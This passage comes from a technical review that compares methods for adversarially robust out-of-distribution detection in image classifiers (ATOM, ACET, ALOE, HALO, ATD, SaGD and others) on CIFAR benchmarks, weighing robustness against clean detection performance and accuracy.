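$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{mined}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(f(z+\delta), K+1)\Big]$$

The word "mined" refers to a selection that ATOM repeats before every pass through the training data:

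1. Draw 400,000 auxiliary images at random and compute the probability that the current network gives to the outlier class for each.
2. Sort them from lowest to highest. The images at the start of the list are the ones that the network finds hardest to tell from the training classes.
3. Skip a fraction q of the list and keep the next 100,000 images.
4. Train on the labelled images and the selected outliers. In each batch, PGD perturbs half of the outliers, with five steps and a budget of 8/255, and the other half stay clean.

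Mining concentrates training on informative outliers, since a network soon learns to reject most web images easily. Chen and colleagues skip the very hardest outliers because the auxiliary collection still contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images. Using separate validation data, they chose values of q that skip 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for CIFAR-100.

At test time, the detector flags an image if the probability of the outlier class is above a threshold. The classifier ignores that class and picks the most probable of the other K classes. An image can therefore count as correctly classified even if the detector flags it.

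Chen and colleagues used a DenseNet for all their models and averaged AUROC over six sets of far outliers. For a fair comparison, they also trained ACET on web images and attacked half of its outliers with the same budget.

| Trained on | Model | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 94.4 | 91.8 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 98.8 | 0.3 |
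| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 91.5 | 97.7 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 95.2 | 99.2 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 75.1 | 76.1 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 75.3 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 74.4 | 89.3 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 75.1 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

In these figures, ATOM matches or beats the plain classifier in accuracy, has the best clean AUROC of the four on both datasets, and is by far the most robust. ACET loses 2.9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

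A small cost appears when the classifier and the detector are evaluated together. Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy by counting an image as correct only if the detector accepted it and the classifier labelled it correctly, with thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution images. ATOM scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.8% for the plain model. On CIFAR-100, ATOM scored 72.7% and the plain model 73.9%.

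The reason is that the detectors reject different images. The plain model flags images on which its confidence is low, and it would have misclassified nearly half of them on CIFAR-10 and about three quarters on CIFAR-100. ATOM would have misclassified only about a quarter of the images it flags on CIFAR-10 and just over half on CIFAR-100, so it discards more images that it would have classified correctly.

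Meinke and colleagues attacked the published models again with stronger methods and a smaller budget of 0.01, and found the ATOM models far less robust than the last column indicates. The CIFAR-10 ATOM model, which had lost no accuracy, was barely robust. The CIFAR-10 ACET model, which had lost about three points of accuracy, withstood the attacks, with an AUROC between 80.5% and 98.3% on four outlier sets.

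### Plain, OE, ATOM and ACET under the same conditions

Meinke and colleagues then retrained ATOM and ACET with the original code. They used a ResNet-18 for every model and a budget of 0.01, and took the training outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs. Each outlier column in the table below gives the clean AUROC first, then the AUROC after an attack on the outliers. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 models.

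| Trained on | Model | Accuracy | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Classrooms | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.01 | 90.0 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 94.91 | 91.1 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 93.63 | 78.3 / 21.7 | 94.4 / 24.1 | 79.8 / 20.1 | 99.5 / 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 93.43 | 86.0 / 4.0 | 99.3 / 4.6 | 89.2 / 3.7 | 99.9 / 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 77.38 | 77.7 | 81.9 | 76.4 | 86.6 |
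| CIFAR-100 | OE | 77.25 | 77.4 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 68.32 | 78.3 / 50.3 | 91.1 / 67.0 | 95.9 / 75.6 | 98.2 / 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 73.02 | 73.0 / 1.4 | 97.8 / 0.7 | 75.8 / 2.6 | 99.9 / 12.8 |

The table omits the attacked AUROC of the plain and OE models, which is below 3% in every case.

On CIFAR-10, ATOM loses 1.4 points of accuracy against the plain classifier and ACET loses 1.6. Both losses are small but unlikely to be due to chance, as the plain classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points over five training runs. On CIFAR-100, ATOM loses 9.1 points and ACET loses 4.4. Outlier exposure alone loses about a tenth of a point on either dataset, so nearly all of the loss comes from the other parts of ATOM and ACET, including the attacks.

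The 1.4-point loss on CIFAR-10 came with only partial robustness. An attacked AUROC of 20% means that the detector rates an attacked outlier as more in-distribution than a random in-distribution image four times out of five, which is much worse than guessing. ATOM still does better than a plain classifier, whose attacked AUROC is close to zero, and it withstood attacks on two sets of shrunken scene photographs almost perfectly. But neither ATOM nor ACET gives useful protection on CIFAR-100 images, house numbers or classrooms.

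ATOM on CIFAR-100 shows the clearest trade of accuracy for robustness in this comparison. Its attacked AUROC ranges from 50% on CIFAR-10 images to 81% on noise. Its clean AUROC averages 90.9% over the four sets, only 1.4 points below outlier exposure, so nearly all of the loss is in accuracy. Stronger attacks of 8/255, about three times the training budget, lowered the attacked AUROC to between 10% and 24%.

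ACET lost 4.4 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, yet its AUROC under attack is below 3% on all three photograph sets. A poor training run can therefore reduce accuracy without making the detector robust.

This is probably what happened on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues also tested the detectors on held-out OpenImages photographs, from the same source as the training outliers. Outlier exposure reached a clean AUROC of 99.7%, while ATOM reached 73.4% and ACET 81.7%, both below the 84.0% of a plain classifier trained without outliers. A detector that does so badly on unaltered images of the kind it trained on has not learned its task, whatever the theoretical limits are. Meinke and colleagues also report that ATOM and ACET training is inconsistent and sometimes produces almost no robustness, which is consistent with Augustin and colleagues' failures with ACET.

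The large losses of clean AUROC on CIFAR-10, such as ATOM's 20-point loss on classrooms relative to outlier exposure, are therefore weak evidence that robustness and clean performance unavoidably conflict. The earlier ACET models are better evidence because their robustness survived strong attacks. They lost roughly two to three points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though some of that may be due to differences in architecture.

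### How attacks on outliers reach the classifier

ACET and ATOM keep the labelled images clean during training, so any loss of accuracy must come from how training on the outliers changes the network. One possible cause is that classification and outlier detection share the same weights. Training on attacked outliers teaches the network not to become more confident when it sees small, fragile patterns. It may then also stop using those patterns to classify in-distribution images, even where they would help.

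Augustin and colleagues found strong signs of this sharing. Their ACET model for CIFAR-10 was trained without attacked in-distribution images, yet it correctly classified 52.3% of such images under perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. The plain and OE models classified none correctly. Hein and colleagues had seen a weaker version of the effect with noise. After ACET training, average confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images was 63%, compared with 100% for the plain model.

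If robustness spreads to the in-distribution images, accuracy on them can fall. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that stops using fragile features loses accuracy, and the size of the loss depends on how well the robust features predict the label on their own. That would explain why ACET lost no accuracy on house numbers, where the shape of a digit is probably enough to identify it. But the house-number model also gained less robustness on in-distribution images, at 28.8%, so it may have given up fewer of the fragile features.

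Low confidence can also spread from outliers to similar in-distribution images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) describe this effect in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* for GOOD, a detector trained on a proven upper bound on confidence rather than on an attack. If some outliers share features with the training classes, a heavy penalty on confidence for those outliers also lowers the network's confidence on a significant part of the in-distribution images. Such outliers are hard to avoid. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and still found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes in the rest.

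A short calculation shows what this does to a network. Suppose the network cannot tell a certain group of training images apart. A share π of them are in-distribution images of class y, the rest are outliers, and λ is 1. The average loss on the group is

$$\pi\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{CE}(p, U)$$

and the probabilities that minimise it are

$$p_y = \pi + \frac{1-\pi}{K} \qquad\quad p_k = \frac{1-\pi}{K} \;\text{ for every other class}$$

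With ten classes and π = 0.9, the network's confidence is 91%. An attack that makes more outliers look like this group lowers π. At π = 0.5, confidence falls to 55%, so the group's in-distribution images score much lower, which reduces clean AUROC.

Accuracy does not have to fall, because the correct class still has the highest probability. But its lead over each other class is exactly π, so it shrinks along with the confidence, and smaller errors in the network's estimates can change the prediction. The same holds for ATOM, whose outlier class takes the probability 1 − π and does not change the order of the other classes. Images that could plausibly belong to either of two classes already have a small lead and should be misclassified first. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, which may partly explain why ATOM lost so much accuracy there.

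Images can belong to such a group if the network computes similar features for them, even if their pixels differ a lot. As the previous section described, even the closest CIFAR-10 images from different classes lie far more than 0.01 apart. The features depend on the architecture and training as well as the data, so a network with better features could separate some of these images and avoid that part of the loss. For images that show a training class but are labelled "outlier", the remedy is instead to leave them out or penalise them less, which ATOM does crudely by skipping the hardest outliers.

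### A one-step attack on synthetic outliers

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* that their method barely changes accuracy and improves clean detection. They take an already trained WideResNet classifier and fine-tune it for ten epochs. Their outliers are about 10,000 images from a generative network, sampled in a way that makes them unrealistic. The network was trained only on in-distribution data, so the method needs no outside collection of outliers.

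The attack targets the energy, a detection score that combines all the logits and is low for familiar inputs. It takes a single step, against the sign of the gradient:

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(z)} \qquad\quad \hat z = z - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z E(z)\big)$$

Training then pushes the network toward uniform predictions on the altered outlier, as in ordinary outlier exposure. Botschen and colleagues set ε to 0.5, far above the 0.01 used in the common comparison. They also trained a control with random noise of comparable strength in place of the attack. The AUROC figures below use the energy as the score and are averages over eight outlier sets.

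| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Clean AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Clean AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.6 | 75.5 | 86.9 | 81.8 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.5 | 75.5 | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 94.5 | 75.0 | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| Outlier exposure with attack | 94.4 | 74.8 | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Accuracy is 0.2 points lower than the plain model's on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points lower on CIFAR-100. Clean AUROC is 3.0 and 9.3 points higher than with ordinary outlier exposure. Most of that gain has little to do with adversarial training, since random noise alone provides 2.8 of the 3.0 points and 6.7 of the 9.3. The test sets are also fairly easy for the method, because they include two kinds of pure noise and don't use either CIFAR dataset as outliers for the other.

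The detector's robustness is much less clear. Botschen and colleagues tested it only with another one-step attack, which it resisted better than ordinary outlier exposure at every budget. But their ordinary outlier exposure model also did surprisingly well, falling below chance only on some outlier sets and only at budgets above 0.75. In Meinke and colleagues' experiments, many-step attacks with a budget of 0.01 reduced outlier exposure's AUROC to below 3%. The models and scores differ, but a gap this large suggests that the one-step test is far too weak to measure robustness.

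Botschen and colleagues also tried PGD in training, but it consistently did worse than the single-step attack. Their results are good evidence that perturbing synthetic outliers can improve clean detection with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that a detector can resist strong attacks with so little loss. The method leaves in-distribution images unperturbed because perturbing them as well significantly reduced performance.

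## Measured costs when in-distribution images are attacked as well

On CIFAR-10, training against attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images has lowered clean AUROC by anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The losses are small at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and much larger at 8/255, the usual budget for robust classifiers. With the same type of network, newer training methods have cut the loss at 8/255 from about 20 points to about five.

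### ALOE and RATIO at small budgets

The most direct method sets both switches in the general objective to 1, so training attacks both the labelled images and the auxiliary outliers. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* introduced this method as ALOE, with a budget of 1/255. RATIO, by Augustin and colleagues, uses the same loss but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation and sets separate budgets for outliers and labelled images. On CIFAR-10, the budget is 1 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for labelled images.

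On a CIFAR image, a pixel budget of 1/255 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to about 0.22, and 8/255 allows up to about 1.74. ALOE's budget of 1/255 is therefore close to RATIO's smaller budget for labelled images, while 8/255 allows perturbations several times longer.

The ALOE experiments used DenseNets trained with web images as auxiliary outliers and tested on six sets of far outliers. In the last column below, the attack perturbs both in-distribution images and outliers by up to 1/255.

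| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | AUROC, both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.1 | 91.6 | 10.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.6 | 98.5 | 25.1 |
| Labelled images attacked, no outliers | 93.0 | 87.2 | 66.7 |
| Labelled images attacked, clean outliers | 93.4 | 97.8 | 78.4 |
| ALOE | 93.9 | 98.3 | 91.3 |

ALOE loses 0.2 points of clean AUROC and 0.7 points of accuracy compared with outlier exposure, but only 0.2 points of accuracy compared with the plain classifier. Attacking the outliers as well as the labelled images seems to do no extra harm, since ALOE scores slightly higher on clean images than the model trained with only the labelled images attacked. Each model comes from a single training run, so differences of half a point could be chance.

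Robustness was harder to achieve at larger attack budgets. ALOE's AUROC was 75.5% under attacks of 4/255, and the experiments include no clean AUROC for that setting.

In the RATIO experiments, every network in the table below is a ResNet-50. The attack on accuracy uses perturbations of length 0.5, and the attack on AUROC perturbs only the outliers, with length 1. The number after each robust model's name is the perturbation budget used on labelled images during training.

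| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean AUROC | AUROC, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| Robust classifier, 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
| RATIO, 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| Robust classifier, 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

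Compared with outlier exposure, the two RATIO models lose 2.9 and 5.3 points of accuracy but only 1.5 and 0.9 points of clean AUROC. Most of the accuracy loss also appears in the robust classifiers trained without outliers. Adding attacked outliers to their training changed accuracy by half a point or less and raised clean AUROC by 2.3 and 6.7 points.

Adding outliers to adversarial training may even have reduced the drop in clean accuracy. RATIO with a budget of 0.25 is as accurate under attack as the robust classifier with a budget of 0.5, yet its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher. Augustin and colleagues point out that both halves of the loss train the network to keep its output constant around an image, so the outliers work like extra training data for robustness. They also report that RATIO was most robust at the end of training, whereas adversarial training alone tends to overfit.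 This fits the theoretical argument that part of the drop in clean accuracy comes from having too few training images.

### OSAD and ATD

OSAD (open-set adversarial defence) trains without outliers. It starts from the loss of a robust classifier, with λ at 0, and adds denoising layers to the network and two tasks to the loss. The network learns to reconstruct the clean image from its attacked version and to solve a self-supervised task on transformed copies of the image. The aim is to teach the network more about the content of familiar images, which should make unfamiliar ones easier to recognise.

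OSAD's original tests attacked the classifier instead of the detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared the two attacks. With the best of four detection scores, OSAD had a clean AUROC of 82.7% on CIFAR-10. Attacking the classifier lowered it only to 81.3%, but attacking the detector lowered it to 54.4%. The same network's clean AUROC ranged from 62.6% to 82.7% across the four scores, so a lower clean AUROC caused by a poorly chosen score can be mistaken for an effect of robust training.

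ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, has three parts:

1. A robust classifier, trained beforehand, turns each image into a list of features. ATD removes the classifier's last layer, which would turn the features into class scores.
2. A generator turns random noise into artificial features that resemble those of in-distribution images.
3. A discriminator D learns to output a value near 1 for in-distribution features and near 0 for the features of auxiliary outliers and for artificial features.

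The discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{ID}}\Big[\log \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D(h(x+\delta))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{aux}}\Big[\log\big(1-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D(h(z+\delta))\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1-D(G(v)))\big]$$

where h computes the features, G is the generator, v is random noise and α is 0.5. The generator tries to make the last term as small as possible. Compared with the general objective, ATD replaces the K class labels with a single choice between in-distribution and outlier. It still attacks both kinds of real image but leaves the artificial features alone, because the generator already produces them to fool the discriminator. The generator works with features because they have fewer dimensions than images and are easier to imitate.

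In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD with food photographs as auxiliary outliers and tested it on eight outlier sets with an attack budget of 8/255. AUROC fell from 94.3% on clean images to 83.7% with attacks on in-distribution images alone, 86.2% with attacks on outliers alone, and 69.3% with attacks on both.

OpenGAN, the non-robust detector that ATD builds on, reached a clean AUROC of 97.1%, so ATD's clean detection cost was 2.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because OpenGAN's scores used information from the other images in the same test batch, which may have raised them, and ATD had the advantage of a robust classifier trained on extra images.

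Azizmalayeri and colleagues report figures of 77.7% for OSAD and 84.7% for ATD on images perturbed to fool the detector. They did not measure clean accuracy for either method.

### HALO's separate terms for clean images and robustness

ALOE's loss contains no clean images, because every image that enters it has already been attacked. HALO, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, keeps separate terms for clean performance and robustness on both sides. Its full loss is

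$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{HALO}} ={}& \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\Big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta_1 \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(p(\tilde x),\tilde y)\Big]\\ &+ \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{aux}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),U\big) + \beta_2 \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z),\,p(z+\delta)\big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

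Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are equal:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The β₁ term penalises any change an attack makes to the output for a labelled image, and the β₂ term does the same for outliers. The weight η sets the overall importance of the outlier terms. By default, η is 2, β₁ and β₂ are both 3, and γ is 0.5.

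A small example with invented numbers shows what the separation changes. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks give the following probabilities to the correct class of one image. The same perturbation is worst for both losses, and the calculation leaves out the term with weight γ.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the clean image | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Probability on the attacked image | 0.40 | 0.60 |
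| ALOE's loss | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| HALO's loss with β₁ = 3 | 2.14 | 0.42 |
| HALO's loss with β₁ = 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Network A is better on the clean image, and network B is better under attack. ALOE's loss is lower for B and does not depend on the clean probabilities. HALO's loss is also lower for B at the default weight, but a low enough weight makes it lower for A. Someone using HALO can therefore choose how much clean performance to give up, which ALOE does not allow at a fixed budget.

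The remaining term, with weight γ, is the helper term. It comes from helper-based adversarial training (HAT), an earlier method for robust classifiers. HAT takes the perturbation δ found by the attack, doubles it, and uses the label that a plain classifier gives to the image with the original perturbation:

$$\tilde x = x + 2\delta \qquad\quad \tilde y = \arg\max_k\; p^{\text{plain}}_k(x+\delta)$$

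If the attack makes the plain classifier label a cat image "dog", the helper term trains the network to give that label at twice the distance from the original image. The other terms still train it to label the image "cat" anywhere within the attack budget. Ordinary adversarial training tends to push the boundary between classes further from the training images than the budget requires, which can put clean test images on the wrong side. The helper term, which HALO applies only to labelled images, limits this excess.

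Lyons Keenan and colleagues expected the helper term to improve detection too, because earlier work had found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better detectors.

### Seven methods compared at 8/255

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran the most informative comparison of these methods. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 for 50 epochs, and gave the robust methods a budget of 8/255. They tested on the two near and four far sets described in the first section. ATOM and ATD used their own detection scores, while the other five methods shared a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities. They trained ATD's underlying classifier without extra images so that ATD had no advantage over the others.

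The AUROC figures below are averages over the six test sets. The attacks used PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Clean AUROC | ID images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Not reported |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 | Not reported |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 80.6 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 | Not reported |
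| OSAD | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 | Not reported |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 | Not reported |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.2 |

ATOM, which attacks only outliers in training, matches outlier exposure on clean images but offers almost no protection when the attacker perturbs in-distribution images. Every method that attacks in-distribution images in training has a lower clean AUROC. This fits the theoretical model with one robust feature, where clean AUROC suffers only if the attacker can perturb both in-distribution and outlier inputs. However, the table cannot confirm that explanation because the methods also differ in other ways.

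The loss in clean AUROC varies widely by method. Compared with outlier exposure, ALOE loses 20 points, OSAD 17.5, ATD 8.6 and HALO just over five. The methods with smaller clean losses are also more robust. HALO beats ALOE by about 15 points on clean images, 25 points when in-distribution images are attacked, 21 points when outliers are attacked and 26 points when both are attacked.

ALOE therefore did not have to lose 20 points to achieve its robustness. With the same type of network, the same data and the same budget, HALO achieved more robustness and lost about a quarter as much. If two-sided robustness at HALO's level unavoidably lowers clean AUROC in this setting, it does so by at most about five points.

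Chance does not explain the gap between ALOE and HALO. In three further training runs, HALO's clean AUROC averaged 92.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Some of the gap may come from how well ALOE was set up. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained ALOE at 8/255, and their study shares four outlier sets with the comparison above. On those four sets, ALOE's clean AUROC averaged about 80% in their experiments and 76% in the comparison above. HALO averaged 89% on the same sets, still about 9 points higher than the better ALOE result.

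The remaining five points are harder to interpret because they might be an unavoidable result of robustness, or another improvement in training might remove them. A more robust detector might also lose more points. HALO is far from reliable under two-sided attack, with an AUROC of 61.8%, and we can't infer from this table how many points a detector would lose to reach 90%.

When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images are attacked, only HALO does better than guessing. ATD comes close only because it does exceptionally well on handwritten digits, and without them its average drops to 39.6%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack only one side, since perturbing both images in a pair effectively doubles the attack budget. Under one-sided attacks, all five methods that attack in-distribution images during training stay above 50%.

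HALO remained robust in further tests. Tripling the number of PGD steps to 120 lowered its two-sided AUROC by less than 0.1 points, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker than PGD.

### The accuracy cost at 8/255

The accuracy figures for TRADES and HALO come from a separate experiment in which Lyons Keenan and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of several models at about 48%. HAT, which uses the helper term but no outliers, reached 83.6% clean accuracy. HALO reached 84.2%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. As with RATIO, adding detection to a robust classifier did not reduce accuracy.

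ATD's accuracy in the comparison should also be close to 83.6%, because it uses a HAT network as its classifier and training the discriminator does not change that network. No similar estimate is possible for ALOE and OSAD.

Making the classifier robust itself lowers clean accuracy. HALO was roughly eleven points below a plain network of the same type, as reported in the first section. Compared with plain classifiers from the same experiments, ALOE lost 0.2 points at a budget of 1/255, and RATIO lost between 2.7 and 5.1 points at its small Euclidean budgets. Networks and training schedules differ across these studies, but the accuracy loss clearly grows with the budget.

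HALO also shifts the main cost from clean detection to classification accuracy. With ALOE at 8/255, the loss in clean detection was enough on its own to make the detector unattractive. HALO's clean detection is close to that of outlier exposure, and its loss in classification accuracy is about twice its loss in clean detection, in percentage points.

### A sharpness-aware defence without outliers

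*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports a much smaller clean detection cost on CIFAR-10. Its method, SaGD, trains a ResNet-18 for 500 epochs and needs no auxiliary outliers. It learns features that place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. The detection score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image.

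Adversarial training can make the loss very sensitive to small changes in the network's weights, which hinders learning. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

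The table shows how each part affects the average AUROC over six outlier sets. The adversarial training uses the Jitter attack, which is designed to move the class probabilities away from the correct label and adds random noise to its objective.

| Adversarial training | Sharpness-aware updates | Clean AUROC | AUROC under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| No | Yes | 96.0 | 78.7 |
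| Yes | No | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 95.8 | 94.7 |

Adversarial training lowered clean AUROC by 1.2 points, and sharpness-aware updates recovered 0.9 of them, leaving a net drop of 0.3 points. This suggests that optimisation difficulties can cause part of the drop in clean AUROC, and that a better training procedure can remove that part.

The choice of training attack had a far larger effect. Clean AUROC fell to 60.3% when Li and colleagues trained with PGD instead of Jitter, and to 52.2% when they used a single-step attack. Other detectors train with PGD without such a large drop, so these figures probably reflect failed training rather than an effect of robustness.

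SaGD's robustness is much less certain than its clean performance. The tests used standard attacks meant to change a classifier's label, which seem to have been weak against the detector. The version of SaGD with no adversarial training kept an AUROC of 72.0% under PGD at 8/255, while the outlier exposure model in the comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues fell to 3% or less. One of the attacks left SaGD's AUROC slightly higher than on clean images. The OSAD experiment showed that a detector can withstand attacks on its classifier and still fail when the attacker targets its detection score. SaGD's loss of 0.3 points on clean images is therefore not comparable with HALO's loss of five.

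### When the clean loss is worth accepting

Researchers disagree about how much clean performance a robust detector can give up. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that weak clean AUROC makes a method less useful, citing TRADES as an example. *RODEO*, which trains a robust detector on generated outliers, treats a slight loss of clean performance as acceptable in return for robustness. The two positions are compatible if the acceptable loss depends on how often attacks occur.

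The six-set averages allow a rough calculation. Suppose an attacker perturbs a random share q of the outliers and leaves in-distribution images alone. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the clean and attacked values:

$$\text{AUROC}(q) = (1-q)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + q\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}$$

At q = 0, outlier exposure beats every robust detector except ATOM, which matches it. HALO overtakes outlier exposure once the attacker perturbs about 6% of outliers, ATD at about 11%, and ALOE at about 26%. A detector like ALOE therefore makes sense only where attacks are common, while HALO is worth using at a much lower attack rate because it loses less performance on clean inputs.

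ATOM is a stronger competitor under this kind of attack. With the figures in the table, HALO overtakes it only when the attacker perturbs about 27% of outliers. That threshold depends on ATOM's attacked AUROC of 64.6%, but ATOM was much less robust on several outlier sets under the stronger attacks described in the previous section. HALO would also overtake ATOM at a much lower fraction of perturbed outliers if the attacker perturbed in-distribution images too.

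The calculation treats all detection errors as equally harmful. If an undetected attacked outlier does more harm than an ordinary mistake, robustness becomes worthwhile at lower rates of attack. The calculation also leaves out classification accuracy, where HALO's loss is larger. The eleven-point drop means about one additional wrong label for every nine clean in-distribution images, which is more than a slight loss when attacks are rare.

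## How the cost changes with the task, the test outliers and the metric

A robust detector can lose nine points of clean AUROC on one set of test outliers and less than one point on another. The loss also depends on the outliers used in training, the images the classifier has to label and the metric. Published losses for the same method therefore vary widely, and sometimes one paper reports a gain where another reports a loss.

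### Near outliers do not always lose the most

Robust training might reduce clean detection most for near outliers, because they resemble the in-distribution images and a detector that stops using fragile features may have little left to tell them apart. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues can test this because it lists every outlier set separately. The table shows the clean AUROC of outlier exposure (OE) and how many points each robust method loses against it.

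| Outliers | Type | OE | Loss with HALO | Loss with ATD | Loss with ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 90.6 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Near | 100.0 | 9.3 | 13.7 | 21.5 |
| House numbers | Far | 99.7 | 5.1 | 13.1 | 19.8 |
| Textures | Far | 96.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Scenes | Far | 93.2 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Far | 99.4 | 7.0 | −0.2 | 28.6 |

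HALO loses the most on the two near sets, but its loss on handwritten digits is almost as large as on CIFAR-100. ATD loses more on house numbers than on CIFAR-100. ALOE loses by far the most on handwritten digits, and its loss on CIFAR-100 is one of its smaller ones.

The better detectors get their lowest scores on near outliers. On CIFAR-100, HALO reaches 83.4% and ATD 80.1%, lower than on any other set. But outlier exposure also does worst there, so many of these errors are not due to robustness. HALO ranks 16.6% of CIFAR-100 pairs wrongly, compared with 9.4% for outlier exposure. On house numbers, the share rises from 0.3% with outlier exposure to 5.4% with HALO, about 17 times as many errors, so nearly all of HALO's errors there are new.

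The losses on MNIST's handwritten digits are surprising because digits look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. TRADES, the robust classifier trained without outliers, scores 51.6% on them, which is close to guessing. Training on outliers raises HALO's score to 92.3%. These figures are less certain than the others because each comes from a single training run and results on MNIST can vary a lot. Lyons Keenan and colleagues left MNIST out for this reason when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution set.

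Azizmalayeri and colleagues' results support the original idea more clearly. On CIFAR-100, ATD scores 13.0 points lower than OpenGAN, the non-robust detector it builds on. On the other eight sets, ATD's scores range from 7.3 points lower to 1.4 points higher. The exact differences are uncertain because OpenGAN's scores may be too high.

Near outliers are usually the hardest to detect, but robust training can reduce detection performance just as much on far outliers.

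### Training and test outliers from the same source

HALO's largest loss, 9.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, probably overstates how much robustness reduces clean detection performance. Outlier exposure has a clean AUROC of 99.97% on this set but 90.6% on the other near set, probably because Lyons Keenan and colleagues used auxiliary outliers from TIN597, a set that comes from the same source as Tiny ImageNet.

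The two sets have no images in common, so the network cannot have memorised the test images. However, images from one source often share faint traces of resizing and compression, which a network can learn to recognise instead of the content.

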